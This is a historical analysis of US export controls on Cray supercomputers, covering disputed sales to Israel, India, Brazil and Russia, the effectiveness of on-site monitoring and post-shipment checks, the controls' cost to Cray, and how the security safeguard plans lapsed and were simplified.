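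The administration reversed the refusal before the end of the year. Under the new policy, computers below 7,000 Mtops no longer counted as supercomputers or needed a security plan. A military buyer still needed a license for a machine of this speed, but lack of access to the site was no longer an automatic obstacle. According to the rule's preamble (U.S. Government Publishing Office text), the administration chose 7,000 Mtops because it expected computers of that speed to be widely available within two years. That is a reasonable argument that refusing the sale would have little lasting effect, but it does not answer the experts' objection, because there was still no access to the site.

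By May 1996 the ministry had asked to use a second computer there, a Digital Equipment machine already in Israel, and to raise its rating from 1,335 to 2,596 Mtops. Upgrades like this could turn a modest export into one that needed much closer review. In a later draft charging letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security accused E&M Computing, an Israeli company, of 16 export violations. One charge concerned a transaction with the Soreq nuclear center involving an upgrade that took a server above 2,000 Mtops.

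Washington was less willing to approve sales to Russia's closed sites. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reported that one disputed machine was an IBM for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that built the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. The IBM was rated at 780 Mtops, less than a third of the rating of the Cray for Israel. Israel was a close partner and said it wanted its computer for codebreaking, while Arzamas-16 was known to design nuclear weapons.

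### Did Washington apply its rules unevenly?

Israelis complained that the United States treated them worse than India, which also stood outside the treaty. Brazil also objected to being singled out. The State Department replied that it gave every application from a country outside the treaty the same careful examination.

| Buyer | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indian weather service | Weather work only, probably with Americans on site | In service in 1989 |
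| Brazilian oil exploration | Seismic data only | Delivered by 1990 |
| Technion | Inspections without notice, offered by the buyer | No license by early 1991 |
| Indian Institute of Science | Cray staff on site, which India refused | India withdrew in 1992 |
| Embraer | No military use or re-export, which Brazil refused to guarantee | Approved in 1990, still blocked in 1992 |
| Israeli university network | Civil use, access for Cray staff, oversight committees | Approved in 1994 |
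| Israeli defense site | No security plan | Refused, then approved in 1995 |

Until 1990 the State Department's answer was mostly fair. India and Brazil each received a computer for one easily recognized purpose, but university orders from India, Brazil and Israel all stalled, including the Technion's.

Washington's treatment of countries seeking supercomputers became harder to defend in the 1990s. In December 1990 President Bush settled applications from Brazil, India and China, but two months later Israel's Technion was still waiting. Four years later Israel received a university computer of the kind India had given up on getting, and one official said this contradicted current policy. He said earlier computers had gone to Israel for joint programs with the United States or for purely civilian work, "not to a network where everybody can log on." Critics asked how Washington could now refuse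 India, China or Pakistan.

Membership of the treaty was also a poor guide to risk. JTA reported that Cray could sell or lease supercomputers to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for oil studies, partly because both countries had signed it. The Saudi machine was a Cray 2, more advanced than the one the Technion wanted. Iraq had also signed, yet it was secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb. Silver, writing in a sealed room in Haifa during Iraq's missile attacks in 1991, found it absurd that Washington thought a small Cray at his university would be dangerous.

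Brazil's complaint was partly about sovereignty. At a meeting in Brasília in September 1992, its officials said that only the United States asked them for post-shipment verification, according to a cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992). They could understand checking that a product was still with its buyer, but not investigating how a country outside the Soviet bloc was using it. The American delegates differed on the purpose of the visits. The customs representative described them mainly as a check on location, while the arms control agency's representative said they could also cover use. A Brazilian official added, unofficially, that the inspections raised a problem of extraterritoriality, because American officials would be checking whether Brazilian companies in Brazil obeyed American law.

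Conditions on Cray sales caused trouble even in the Netherlands, a NATO ally. The Delft University of Technology bought a Cray T3E that citizens of Iran, Iraq and some other countries were not supposed to use, but the university had staff and students from those countries. Members of the Dutch parliament asked questions about the restriction. According to the Dutch trade paper Computable, Cray then consulted the Commerce Department and learned that it had interpreted the condition too strictly, and the excluded users got access.

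## Did on-site monitoring prevent misuse?

On-site monitoring probably prevented some misuse, but the public evidence is thin. Monitored supercomputers seem to have stayed at their approved sites, and the safeguards made it hard for outsiders to use them. It is much less likely that a monitor could have recognized a weapons calculation run by an authorized user on a computer shared by many scientists. American officials expected monitoring to deter misuse, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed export checks in 1998 and 2004 but did not audit a site operating under a full security safeguard plan in either review, and there may be no public audit of such a site.

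### Keeping the computer in place

One task of a safeguard is to keep the computer at the address on the license, with no parts missing and no unauthorized upgrade. In the early 1990s, Goodman and colleagues counted just over 300 large Crays in use, plus nearly 100 of a smaller model. They thought it relatively easy to keep track of so few machines, especially since one company made them all and each took considerable effort to install. A buyer who secretly moved a Cray would also have had to run it without Cray's engineers. The accounts of the disputed sales mention no buyer who did this.

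The best-documented diversion of the 1990s involved computers sold without any safeguards. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American computers that were exported without a license. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine.

GAO also asked government agencies whether countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers after delivery. The agencies had no evidence of it, but they had not looked very hard. GAO's Harold Johnson testified at a September 1998 Senate hearing that embassy staff made most of the visits and often lacked the expertise to detect an upgrade (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). Special teams from Washington could probably detect one.

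### What a visit could establish

A post-shipment verification is a visit by officials to check on an exported item after delivery. Over three years, embassy staff made 20 such visits to computers of all kinds, and special teams made 19 more in 1997. American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licenses. China had allowed no visits. Britain, Germany and France did not admit American inspectors either, but they made the checks themselves and reported the results.

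GAO concluded that these visits showed where a computer was, but not how it was being used. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal. They did not think the visiting officials could determine it, partly because those officials had no specific training in computers. GAO reported no experiment or example to support this opinion, but the department's weapons laboratories ran nuclear design programs on such machines, so their staff were well placed to judge.

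According to GAO, experts could verify a computer's use by analyzing its internal data, although this would be expensive and intrusive. A full safeguard plan provided for such checks, but by 1998 the government was not making them. Commerce Department officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did so. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered exporters responsible for monitoring the safeguard plans.

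These admissions mean that the list of conditions in the 1996 rule is a poor guide to what the government inspected. We can't infer from them how closely anyone watched India's weather Cray between 1989 and 1994, when Americans were probably on site.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) has better figures, but they cover all goods with both civilian and military uses, from computers to chemicals. The report examined licenses for 14 "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia, in fiscal years 2000 to 2002:

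| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Licenses approved | 7,680 |
| Post-shipment checks completed | 428 (6 percent of licenses) |
| Checks with a favorable result | 82 percent |
| Favorable results although no agent saw the item | 62 |
| Checks made at the importer's office instead of the user's | 104 |

More than one in six of the favorable results therefore came from checks in which the agent never saw the item. Commerce also concentrated its checks on the goods and destinations that worried it most, so the 82 percent is not an estimate of how many buyers overall obeyed their conditions.

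GAO surveyed the 35 agents who had made these visits, and 26 replied. About two-thirds found it easy to assess whether a buyer was complying with the conditions placed on a computer, but about three-quarters did not find this easy for information systems, which included software. This fits the laboratories' view that it is easier to check a computer than the work done on it.

GAO also contacted 25 companies that American officials had checked. Nine said the officials had not asked about the license conditions, and only five had a copy of them. Some Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale. Supercomputer buyers with a safeguard plan were probably better informed, since they had signed a document listing their obligations.

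Preparation could make a visit more useful. In February 2003, a team of government engineers spent a day studying chipmaking equipment before inspecting some in China. They were then able to confirm that the company had complied with its license, not just that the equipment was at the right address.

### Keeping out barred users

This safeguard succeeds only if no barred person uses the computer in the building, over a telephone line or through a colleague. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the restrictions in the safeguard plans controlled access and would continue to do so, but they gave no figures for attempted or successful intrusions.

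The best public example of a success is still the Indian weather center's refusal to let aeronautical engineers use its Cray. Successes like this are more likely to become known than failures. The engineers complained about the refusal, but someone who borrowed a password would have had a strong reason to hide it.

One failure became public when a technician let two Israelis use a Cray at Los Alamos from his garage. A full safeguards plan would have made this kind of remote access less likely at a foreign buyer's site because it prohibited most remote terminals, but an employee there could just as easily have run a program for a friend.

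### Could an inspector recognize a weapons calculation?

To prevent misuse, monitors would have to catch forbidden programs often enough that nobody could count on running one undetected, without stopping much legitimate science. A fair test would be to have weapons designers hide a few calculations among a university's ordinary work and see how many the monitors found, but nobody seems to have published one.

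The main difficulty is that weapons designers use the same numerical methods as other scientists. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, a history of the laboratories' role in supercomputing, identifies two main kinds of calculation in weapons design. One is mesh computation, the grid method that weather forecasters also use. The other is Monte Carlo modeling, which uses random numbers to simulate what happens to each of a large number of particles, such as neutrons. Engineers also use it to design shielding for civilian reactors, and hospitals use it to plan radiation treatment.

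An inspector would have had several kinds of evidence, all with weaknesses:

| Evidence | What might look suspicious | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Equations that the approved project does not need | A general-purpose program contains many equations, and the description of the object is usually in a separate input file |
| Running time | A job that takes far longer than usual | Research programs change often, and a user can divide a long job into short ones |
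| Memory use | A sudden change in the amount | It depends mostly on the number of cells, whatever they represent |
| Output | Pressures or time scales that do not fit the project | A user can save only a few numbers or delete the file |

Memory use alone could not show monitors what a program was simulating. A program that stores 20 numbers for each cell in a 200 by 200 grid needs 800,000 words of memory, whether the cells represent air or uranium. That is a fifth of the memory in the Cray India used for weather forecasting.

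A program's input would often be the most revealing evidence, because it specifies the shape and materials of the object being simulated. A file describing a metal sphere would be very hard to explain at a weather center, but scientists at a university with a fusion program would have legitimate reasons to study matter at extreme temperatures and pressures. An inspector would have to understand both fusion research and weapons design to tell the projects apart, and even then might only suspect misuse.

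Goodman and colleagues doubted that logs could settle such questions. They acknowledged that the difficulty of telling applications apart as they ran had "plagued" earlier attempts to limit computers to approved work. One of them, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the Russian weapons laboratory, and presumably knew how closely a weapons program could resemble a civilian one.

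To involve people who understood the science, the paper recommended that a proposed computer center in Russia have a commission that included the Western and Russian researchers who used the machine, the manufacturer, and export officials. The users would work on joint projects, so a Western physicist would know what a Russian colleague's program was supposed to do. This would have been much better than annual visits by an untrained official, but it would have worked only for research the Russians were willing to share, and it would have relied on scientists to report their own collaborators.

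Still, the Wisconsin Academy Review article was too pessimistic in calling effective inspection of a shared university computer impossible, because monitors can create a real risk of discovery without recognizing every forbidden job. If they examined one job in 20 at random and recognized a weapons calculation half the time, a single forbidden job would have a 2.5 percent chance of being discovered. Over 20 such jobs, the chance of catching at least one would be about 40 percent. A designer who wanted to compare many versions of a warhead would therefore take a much larger risk than someone who needed to run only one job.

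These numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on the monitors wanting to find misuse. If the buyer's security staff took part in the misuse, only the exporter's staff or an American inspector was likely to expose it.

### Was deterrence enough?

Monitoring might have deterred misuse even if it rarely caught anyone, because potential violators did not know how good it was. Officials reasoned this way in 1985 when they judged that misuse was unlikely if users expected someone to check their work. The State Department papers record this judgment but give no evidence for it. The judgment covered only "production work", meaning full-scale calculations, on military or intelligence problems.

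The officials were also considering a different situation, in which Soviet-bloc scientists used computers inside the United States, where they worked among Americans and could be expelled. A foreign government with a Cray in its own building had less to fear. It could order the staff who guarded the machine to cooperate with its weapons designers, and it might have accepted losing Cray's maintenance for a sufficiently important weapons project.

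The later system of post-shipment checks had weaker penalties. From fiscal year 2000 to 2002, Commerce put 53 companies on a watch list after 81 unfavorable checks worldwide. The list was secret, and companies on it could still receive licenses. Commerce officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a check. GAO acknowledged that the visits "may have some deterrent value" but did not try to measure it. The list could hardly deter companies that did not know about it, although the prospect of a visit might have made some buyers more careful.

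Even if monitoring deterred misuse of a Cray, the user could run weapons calculations on another computer. According to GAO, a June 1998 Energy Department study found that a new nuclear state would probably be able to make only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

If Johnston is right that the early controls worked because of the nature of the machines, the controls might have worked nearly as well with fewer inspections, as long as Cray's engineers kept visiting.

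### The buyers who accepted monitoring

Even a reliable record of no violations would be hard to interpret, because the monitored computers went only to buyers who had agreed to scrutiny. A government that planned to use a supercomputer for weapons had good reason to refuse the conditions and build its own machine or buy one elsewhere. The buyers who accepted the conditions may have complied because they never intended to misuse the computers.

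This kind of selection could be a success for the controls as a whole, since strict conditions might make a dangerous buyer give up before any monitoring began. But a refusal did not prove bad intentions. India and Brazil objected to foreign supervision on grounds of sovereignty, and a country could do so whether or not it wanted to design missiles on the computer.

A proper test would compare similar buyers with and without monitoring. The closest available comparison is between two weather centers. The center in New Delhi turned the engineers away from its monitored Cray, while weapons scientists got time on the unmonitored Galaxy-II at the center in Beijing.

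The contrast favors monitoring, but the two centers differed in other ways. The scientists in Beijing were apparently preparing for a Galaxy-II of their own, so they would have had less reason to test their software on a Cray. The evidence also came from different sources. Indian newspapers reported a refusal that the engineers resented, while the CIA learned about the work in Beijing from secret intelligence. If anyone secretly misused the Cray in New Delhi, the newspapers might never have found out.

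## What did the controls cost Cray and the US computer industry?

The export controls probably put only a few percent of Cray's revenue at risk, and they contributed little to the company's decline in the 1990s. The cost that critics quoted most often, $9.3 billion a year, covered every kind of controlled export. Cray did lose some orders, and other customers may have bought elsewhere without asking for a license. But competition from cheaper computers hurt the company much more, and it also had trouble selling to the Japanese government and to the US military, whose budget was shrinking.

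### The industry's case

Manufacturers complained that licenses took too long and that the security conditions offended buyers. They argued that foreign rivals would win the orders they lost, leaving American companies with less money for research that the Defense Department relied on.

Kuttner's *Industrial Policy in Reverse* made this case at length in late 1990 for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group. He thanked, among others, managers at Intel and the American Electronics Association for their advice, as well as Willard Workman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who later criticized the loss of the Bangalore order. The study is therefore better evidence of the industry's views than of the size of its losses.

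According to Kuttner, the United States took an average of 54 days to process an export application, and more than 100 days for one in 20. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry took two or three days. It had a staff of 25 for about 10,000 applications a year, while the United States had nearly 1,000 officials for about 200,000. These figures cover all controlled goods, and the review of a disputed supercomputer sale could take far longer. Johnston says the review of the Bangalore sale took four years, although the dates he gives, 1990 and 1993, are only about three years apart.

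Kuttner also reported that customers disliked the round-the-clock monitoring and the logging software. He claimed the software took up a good deal of the machine's capacity, but gave no figure. Computer centers usually kept usage logs for billing anyway, so buyers probably objected more to the intrusion than to the lost computing time. He wrote that Japanese salesmen always promised less red tape. In his view, American supercomputers still offered more computing power for the money, but many customers would accept a slightly worse machine to avoid the trouble.

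A lost order could also lead to later losses. *The Supercomputer Industry* (Gilliam 1993), a paper by a National Security Agency employee studying at the National Defense University, quoted the economist Laura Tyson's view that the first company to install a supercomputer often gains a lasting advantage. A customer that has written its programs for one maker's computers has good reason to buy its next machine from the same company.

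The argument about defense research started from Cray's size. Kuttner put its sales at about $750 million a year, compared with $18 billion for Fujitsu, $32 billion for NEC and $50 billion for Hitachi. The Japanese companies could pay for supercomputer research out of their other businesses, but Cray had none. American supercomputer makers sold about three-quarters of their output to customers outside the government, so the weapons laboratories depended on companies that the laboratories' orders alone could not support. The industry was still using this argument a decade later. In testimony to a Senate committee, Hoydysh (2000) quoted a Pentagon advisory board's warning that computer companies earned 50 to 60 percent of their revenue abroad and would have less to spend on research if the government restricted exports.

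### The Allen panel

The $9.3 billion figure came from a 1987 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff. It was economic consultant William Finan's estimate of the direct cost of national security export controls in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, which described a draft of the report. Finan also calculated that the controls had eliminated 188,000 jobs and, including the effects on other businesses, had cost $17.1 billion in all. Panel members heard repeatedly during a trip to Europe that companies were replacing American suppliers. The panel concluded that the controls "fail to promote both military security and economic vitality", as Mervis reported in *U.S. Controls Hamper Trade With Allies*.

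Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who championed the controls, dismissed the report as the work of "largely interested parties". The panel included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, but also a former defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and Bobby Ray Inman, who had released a CIA report in 1982 warning of a "hemorrhage" of American technology to the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's own figures implied that letting the Soviet military have the controlled technology would force the United States to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defense. The panel doubted these estimates, and the Pentagon refused to show it the supporting data.

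Finan's $9.3 billion estimate cannot measure what the controls cost the supercomputer industry, because it was about twelve times Cray's annual sales. The panel was more cautious than many who quoted it, finding that export controls were "not a leading cause" of the recent decline in American high-technology trade, though they might make it worse.

According to Johnston, the Council on Competitiveness, a business-oriented group that favored trade, later calculated that the controls on fast computers remaining after the 1993 reforms had cost American companies $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. That is about $52,000 in sales per job, close to the $49,000 implied by the Allen panel's figures. The similarity suggests that both job totals were calculated from estimated sales, not by counting workers who had lost their jobs.

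Much of the $640 million probably came from workstation makers. The Clinton administration estimated that its reforms opened a $35 billion market to workstation and personal computer companies. Delay also hurt these companies more. A representative of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, testified in 1994 that its products had an average life of only 18 months, so a 54-day wait would use up a tenth of the time it had to sell a new model.

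### How much of Cray's revenue was at stake?

Kuttner put Cray's annual sales at $750 million. In the State Department's 1985 count, about 40 percent of American supercomputers were abroad. If Cray earned the same share of its revenue abroad, its exports came to roughly $300 million a year. This estimate is probably a little high, because the count left out the Pentagon's own machines.

It is harder to estimate how much of this came from countries that needed strict safeguards. Most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan, but Fitzwater gave no percentage. The table assumes that between 5 and 20 percent went to countries of concern:

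| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray's exports per year | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Share to countries needing strict safeguards | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Revenue at stake per year | $15 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| Share of Cray's total revenue | 2% | 4% | 8% |

Not all of this revenue was lost, since Washington approved many such sales. The disputed orders themselves give a smaller figure:

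| Cray's customer | Approximate price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indian weather service | $20 million | Delivered after a long delay |
| Indian Institute of Science | $10 million | Lost |
| Technion | $3.5 million, with related equipment | No license by 1991 |
| Chinese weather service | $8 million | Approved, delivery uncertain |
| Israeli university network | $2 million | Approved after months of argument |

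The price for the Israeli network is a rough estimate by the Wisconsin Project. The five orders were worth $43.5 million in total, or about three weeks of Cray's revenue. Cray apparently lost two of them, from Bangalore and the Technion, which were worth $13.5 million in total, or less than one week's revenue.

Cray also lost the maintenance work on machines it did not sell. Dungworth (1995) told Cray's customers in *CRI Service Report* that the service division brought in $189 million in 1994, about eight-ninths of it from maintenance. Cray then had just over 600 machines in use, so maintenance brought in an average of about $280,000 a year per machine. At that rate, two more machines would have added about $2.8 million over five years, or somewhat more if they were large.

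These figures exclude customers who never applied. If the red tape drove away one in 20 buyers in countries that did not need strict safeguards, Cray would have lost about $14 million a year, more than it lost on Bangalore and the Technion together. Kuttner's account of the Japanese sales pitch makes it likely that Cray lost some buyers this way, but he named no customer who chose a Japanese supercomputer to avoid the red tape.

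The effect on research was probably modest too. If Cray spent 15 percent of its revenue on research, losing the whole $30 million in the middle estimate would have cut its research budget by $4.5 million a year.

### Did foreign companies take the lost sales?

Supporters of the controls replied that the government refused very few applications. Kuttner put the refusal rate at 1 to 2 percent, and the Yomiuri Shimbun article at less than 2 percent. But that rate leaves out applications that stalled until the buyer gave up, as India did in Bangalore, and customers who went elsewhere from the start. It also covers all controlled goods, most of them far less sensitive than a Cray.

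Buyers affected by the controls had few other suppliers. Japan, the only serious alternative, had agreed to common rules. Despite complaints that Japan enforced them laxly, in none of the known disputes did a Japanese company deliver a supercomputer that Washington had refused to supply. Johnston reports a similar argument that if India had to develop its own supercomputer, nobody else must have been offering it an equivalent one. The dispute cost Cray $10 million, none of which went to Fujitsu or NEC.

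GAO found in 1998 that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included India, China and Israel. The controls were much looser by then, so this is weaker evidence about the 1980s. GAO also found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to obey American controls wherever they operated.

The Yomiuri Shimbun article exaggerated in claiming that Japanese supercomputers could compete only with the slowest American models. In 1996 NEC's American subsidiary beat Cray in the bidding for a weather-modeling computer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, an early Cray customer, according to the Cato Institute. Cray complained that NEC was selling the machine for less than a fifth of its cost, and the Commerce Department upheld the complaint. Even so, the center had been willing to use a Japanese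 supercomputer for demanding work.

### Selling to the Japanese government

Cray had a strong position in most of the world. Gilliam put its share of the market for large supercomputers at 67 percent, against 20 percent for Fujitsu and 6 percent for NEC. In Japan, Cray had 25 percent of the machines in commercial use but only 8 percent of those in the public sector, which included government-funded universities and laboratories. American export controls cannot explain this gap, because Japan was exempt from the safeguards that other buyers had to accept.

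Price was one obstacle, since Japanese makers gave public customers discounts that some estimates in the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Market for U.S. Firms* put as high as 80 percent. American companies also complained that Japanese agencies issued vague specifications and never explained why an American bid had failed. In August 1987 the two governments agreed on guidelines for public purchases. Two months later Control Data won an order from the Tokyo Institute of Technology for a $21.6 million machine, but it could not deliver on time and had to pay a penalty.

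A second agreement in June 1990 was much more detailed. The U.S. Trade Representative's *Japan Supercomputer Procurement Agreement (1990)* applied to computers with a peak speed of at least 300 megaflops. Japanese agencies had to announce their plans publicly, test the competing machines on programs typical of their work, and exclude any supplier that had helped write the specifications. Japan also promised to seek budgets based on the prices private companies paid. This mattered because a university with only a fifth of the normal price to spend could buy only from a company willing to give that large a discount. Agencies had to reject bids whose low prices broke Japan's competition law, and losing bidders could complain to a review board.

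Over roughly the next two years, American companies won three of nine public orders. Cray challenged a fusion institute's decision to lease an NEC machine, but a Japanese panel upheld it. The American government, meanwhile, had not bought a supercomputer from any Japanese or other foreign company as of 1993, according to Gilliam.

These contracts were large compared with the sales disputed under the export controls. Two orders the size of Control Data's would have brought Cray about as much as all five of its disputed orders combined.

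### Why Cray declined

Dungworth reported that service made up about 20 percent of Cray's revenue in 1994, which implies total revenue of roughly $945 million. Sales in 1995 were $676 million, according to *Cray Research, Inc*, a company history, so revenue fell by more than a quarter in one year.

In 1994 Cray was selling more computers than ever, but cheaper ones. Qualters (1995), in *Cray Research Software Report*, reported that Cray shipped a record number of systems that year, 40 percent more than in 1993, and that its installed base grew by 20 percent. That means it shipped at least 100 machines. Its revenue excluding service income was about $756 million, or at most $7.6 million per machine, compared with an average supercomputer price of $14 million in the mid-1980s.

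Machines that linked many ordinary microprocessors were pushing prices down. Gilliam cited estimates that they could do some work at a tenth or even a twentieth of the cost of a traditional supercomputer, though they were hard to program. Intel and Thinking Machines already had well over half of this market in 1991. Cray brought out its own parallel machine, the T3D, and expected more than $120 million in sales from parallel systems in 1994, according to Tech Monitor. But some of those customers would presumably have bought one of Cray's more expensive vector machines if it hadn't sold parallel ones.

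The fall in 1995 was also partly due to timing. Cray's new top model would not ship in volume until the second half of the year, so customers had reason to wait. But demand had already weakened before 1995. Tech Monitor reported that new orders in the first quarter of 1994 were worth $59 million, down from $124 million a year before.

Gilliam expected falling defense budgets to reduce military purchases as well, and the Pentagon's purchasing plan favored parallel machines. He did not estimate how much this would cost Cray. If the government bought a quarter of Cray's output, as Kuttner's figures suggest, a one-sixth drop in those orders would have cost the company about $31 million a year, slightly more than the middle estimate for all the revenue at stake under strict safeguards.

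Two other American companies failed, but export controls played no visible part. Seymour Cray left Cray Research, which he had founded, to start Cray Computer. Its only order came from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, which canceled it in December 1991 because of delays. Steve Chen, another former Cray designer, founded Supercomputer Systems, which closed in January 1993 after IBM stopped funding it. By some estimates, IBM had provided more than $100 million. When Supercomputer Systems closed, neither company had delivered a machine at home or abroad.

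The timing also suggests that export controls were not the main cause of Cray Research's decline. The company led the world market while the rules were strict, and its revenue fell after Washington relaxed them in February 1994. The 1995 drop of about $269 million was more than four times the high estimate of the revenue at stake, $60 million, and a restriction that was being relaxed is unlikely to have caused a sudden new loss. Earlier research cuts could have weakened Cray's later products, but probably not by much if they were around $4.5 million a year.

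Cray accepted a takeover offer from Silicon Graphics early in 1996, and Cray Research's *Form 8-K* (1996) dates the change of control to April 2.

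## What happened to the safeguards as computers became faster?

Most supercomputer safeguards ended without anyone repealing them. A February 1994 rule released buyers from their license conditions once exporters could ship the same machine under a general license. Each later increase in the speed limits could therefore end the guards, logs and inspections at computers already in use. A January 1996 reform made safeguards discretionary and left exporters to judge many civilian buyers themselves. A shorter version of the security safeguard plan survived, and in 2026 American rules still required one for licensed sales of fast computers to certain countries.

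### How license conditions lapsed

The Bureau of Export Administration added the lapse rule, section 772.1(h), to its regulations on February 24, 1994, in the same notice that raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 Mtops. The rule applied to goods shipped under a validated license with conditions. Once such goods became eligible for a general license, the exporter and the foreign buyer were "no longer bound by the conditions". The rule did not require either to apply for release or notify anyone.

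Suppose a university in a country on the American nuclear proliferation list bought a 300-Mtops computer in 1993. The general license for most friendly destinations, called GFW, covered only computers below 195 Mtops, so the exporter needed a validated license and the university had to accept a security plan. On February 24, 1994, the GFW limit for that country rose to 500 Mtops. From that day the university no longer had to guard the computer, even though the machine itself had not changed.

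The general-license limit decided the matter, not the supercomputer threshold. An 800-Mtops computer at the same university would no longer have counted as a supercomputer, but it would have kept its conditions because it was above 500 Mtops. The result also depended on the country:

| Location of the 300-Mtops computer | General-license limit after the change | License conditions |
|---|---|---|
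| Eligible country on the nuclear list | 500 Mtops | Ended |
| Other eligible country | 1,000 Mtops | Ended |
| China and the remaining COCOM-controlled countries | No higher than 260 Mtops | Continued |
| Iran, Syria, or the South African military or police | No general license for such a computer | Continued |

GFW covered most of the world outside the former Soviet bloc. The notice did not name India among the exceptions, so India's weather Cray, at about 316 Mtops, very probably belonged in the first row. That would explain why American security there reportedly ended in 1994.

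Some limits outlasted the license conditions. The buyer still had to follow the rules on re-export, and the government could still punish earlier violations. Exporters could not use a general license for a sale that they knew would support certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. But the logs and inspections that might have revealed a violation ended with the license conditions.

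### The 1996 reform

In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration removed the separate section on supercomputers and moved the 36 possible safeguards into the general section on computers. The government could apply the safeguards at its discretion, and many sales no longer needed a license.

The notice's example was a graphics workstation rated at 5,000 Mtops for a civilian customer in India, a third-tier country with a civilian limit of 7,000 Mtops. The exporter could ship the workstation without asking the government, although its rating was almost 16 times that of the weather Cray that Americans had guarded two years earlier.

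Exporters had to decide whether a buyer was really civilian, because the limit for military buyers and suspected weapons makers was only 2,000 Mtops. GAO observed in 1998 that this was particularly difficult in China, where civilian and military users can be hard to tell apart. Exporters also had to record the buyer, rating, value and intended use of every computer of 2,000 Mtops or more, but GAO found that the government received incomplete information.

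The new general license for computers above 2,000 Mtops, called G-CTP, kept two of the old conditions. Buyers could not let restricted nationals, such as Iranians and Syrians, use the computer, and could not pass it on without authorization. The ban on users of certain nationalities was the oldest of the safeguards, and it remained after the guards and password checks that had enforced it were dropped.

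The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. By 1998, American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute in Changsha.

Congress asked GAO to examine the decision behind the reform. The administration had relied heavily on the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, and GAO concluded that the study lacked evidence for its claim that these computers had become uncontrollable. The study also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. Its principal author replied that the government's data were too poor to do so. The administration had not done its own threat analysis.

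GAO also found in September 1998 that computers above 2,000 Mtops were not readily available to third-tier countries from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The administration had expected 7,000-Mtops machines to become widely available within two years, and that period had already ended. Its forecast counted American products, while GAO was looking for foreign ones, so the two do not quite conflict. But if American companies were the main source, American controls could still have made a difference.

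That opportunity probably didn't last long, because a government can keep track of a few hundred Crays but not of chips made for the mass market. A 1999 policy statement on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website reported that companies planned to sell individual chips rated above 2,000 Mtops by late 1999 or early 2000.

### The standard plan of the 2000s

The speed limits kept rising. In October 2000 the Commerce Department set a single limit of 28,000 Mtops for third-tier countries, ending the stricter treatment of military buyers. Three months later it raised the limit to 85,000, according to its *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*. The department approved only 32 licenses for computers in fiscal year 2001 and returned 39 applications, most often because the sale did not need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced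 a limit of 190,000 Mtops that December for all but embargoed and sanctioned countries.

For the few sales that still needed a license, officials mostly stopped choosing safeguards from the long list. About 90 percent of licenses for third-tier countries came with the standard safeguard plan, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which was on the bureau's website in 2004.

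Universities, military buyers and buyers of especially fast machines usually needed their own government's certification as well. The American exporter could brief the foreign officials but was not allowed to handle the signed plan. The buyer had to take the plan to its government, which delivered it to the U.S. embassy. This kept the exporter, which had the most to gain from the sale, from forging or altering the document.

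The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, as posted in 2008, contained the full text of the standard plan. It was much lighter than the 1996 list:

| Subject | Conditions available in 1996 | Standard plan in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter's staff | At the site or readily available | No role at the site |
| Checking programs | Certification before a program could run at full power | Inspection "as necessary" |
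| Usage logs | Inspected daily, kept for a year | Inspected as far as necessary, kept for two years |
| Outside audit | Quarterly, by an independent consultant | None |
| American inspection | At short notice, at least yearly | At short notice, with no minimum frequency |
| Committees and peer review | Required for some buyers | None |
| Maintenance and spare parts | Under the exporter's control | Not mentioned |
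| Signature | Buyer, with its government's certification | Buyer |

Officials could add conditions for a risky buyer, but under the standard plan no outsider was regularly present. The buyer's security staff approved users, supervised passwords and decided how closely to read the logs. By 1998, however, Commerce was neither reviewing logs nor making short-notice visits, so the shorter plan was closer to what the government did. Keeping the logs for two years was an improvement, because an inspector who came late would find more of them.

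The plan also defined "computational access," a term that the 1996 list had used without explaining. It meant the ability to create, load or execute a program, and it included system administration. It did not include retrieving stored data or entering transactions into an approved program, such as a bank's. A scientist therefore needed computational access to start a new forecast on a weather center's computer, but not to download yesterday's.

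The newer rules on remote access suited the internet better than the old rules on remote terminals, which had regulated equipment and telephone lines. Remote computational access required Commerce's permission, and the buyer then had to keep a record of every user. Under the 2004 guidance, each remote site where users could run any program might have to sign its own addendum. A large corporation whose remote staff could run only certain business programs needed only one plan.

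The 1996 list had prohibited work done on behalf of restricted nationals, but the shorter standard plan prohibited only access by the nationals themselves. Read literally, the plan let a Syrian engineer ask a colleague at the computer center to run a program and send back the results, as long as the work matched the approved use.

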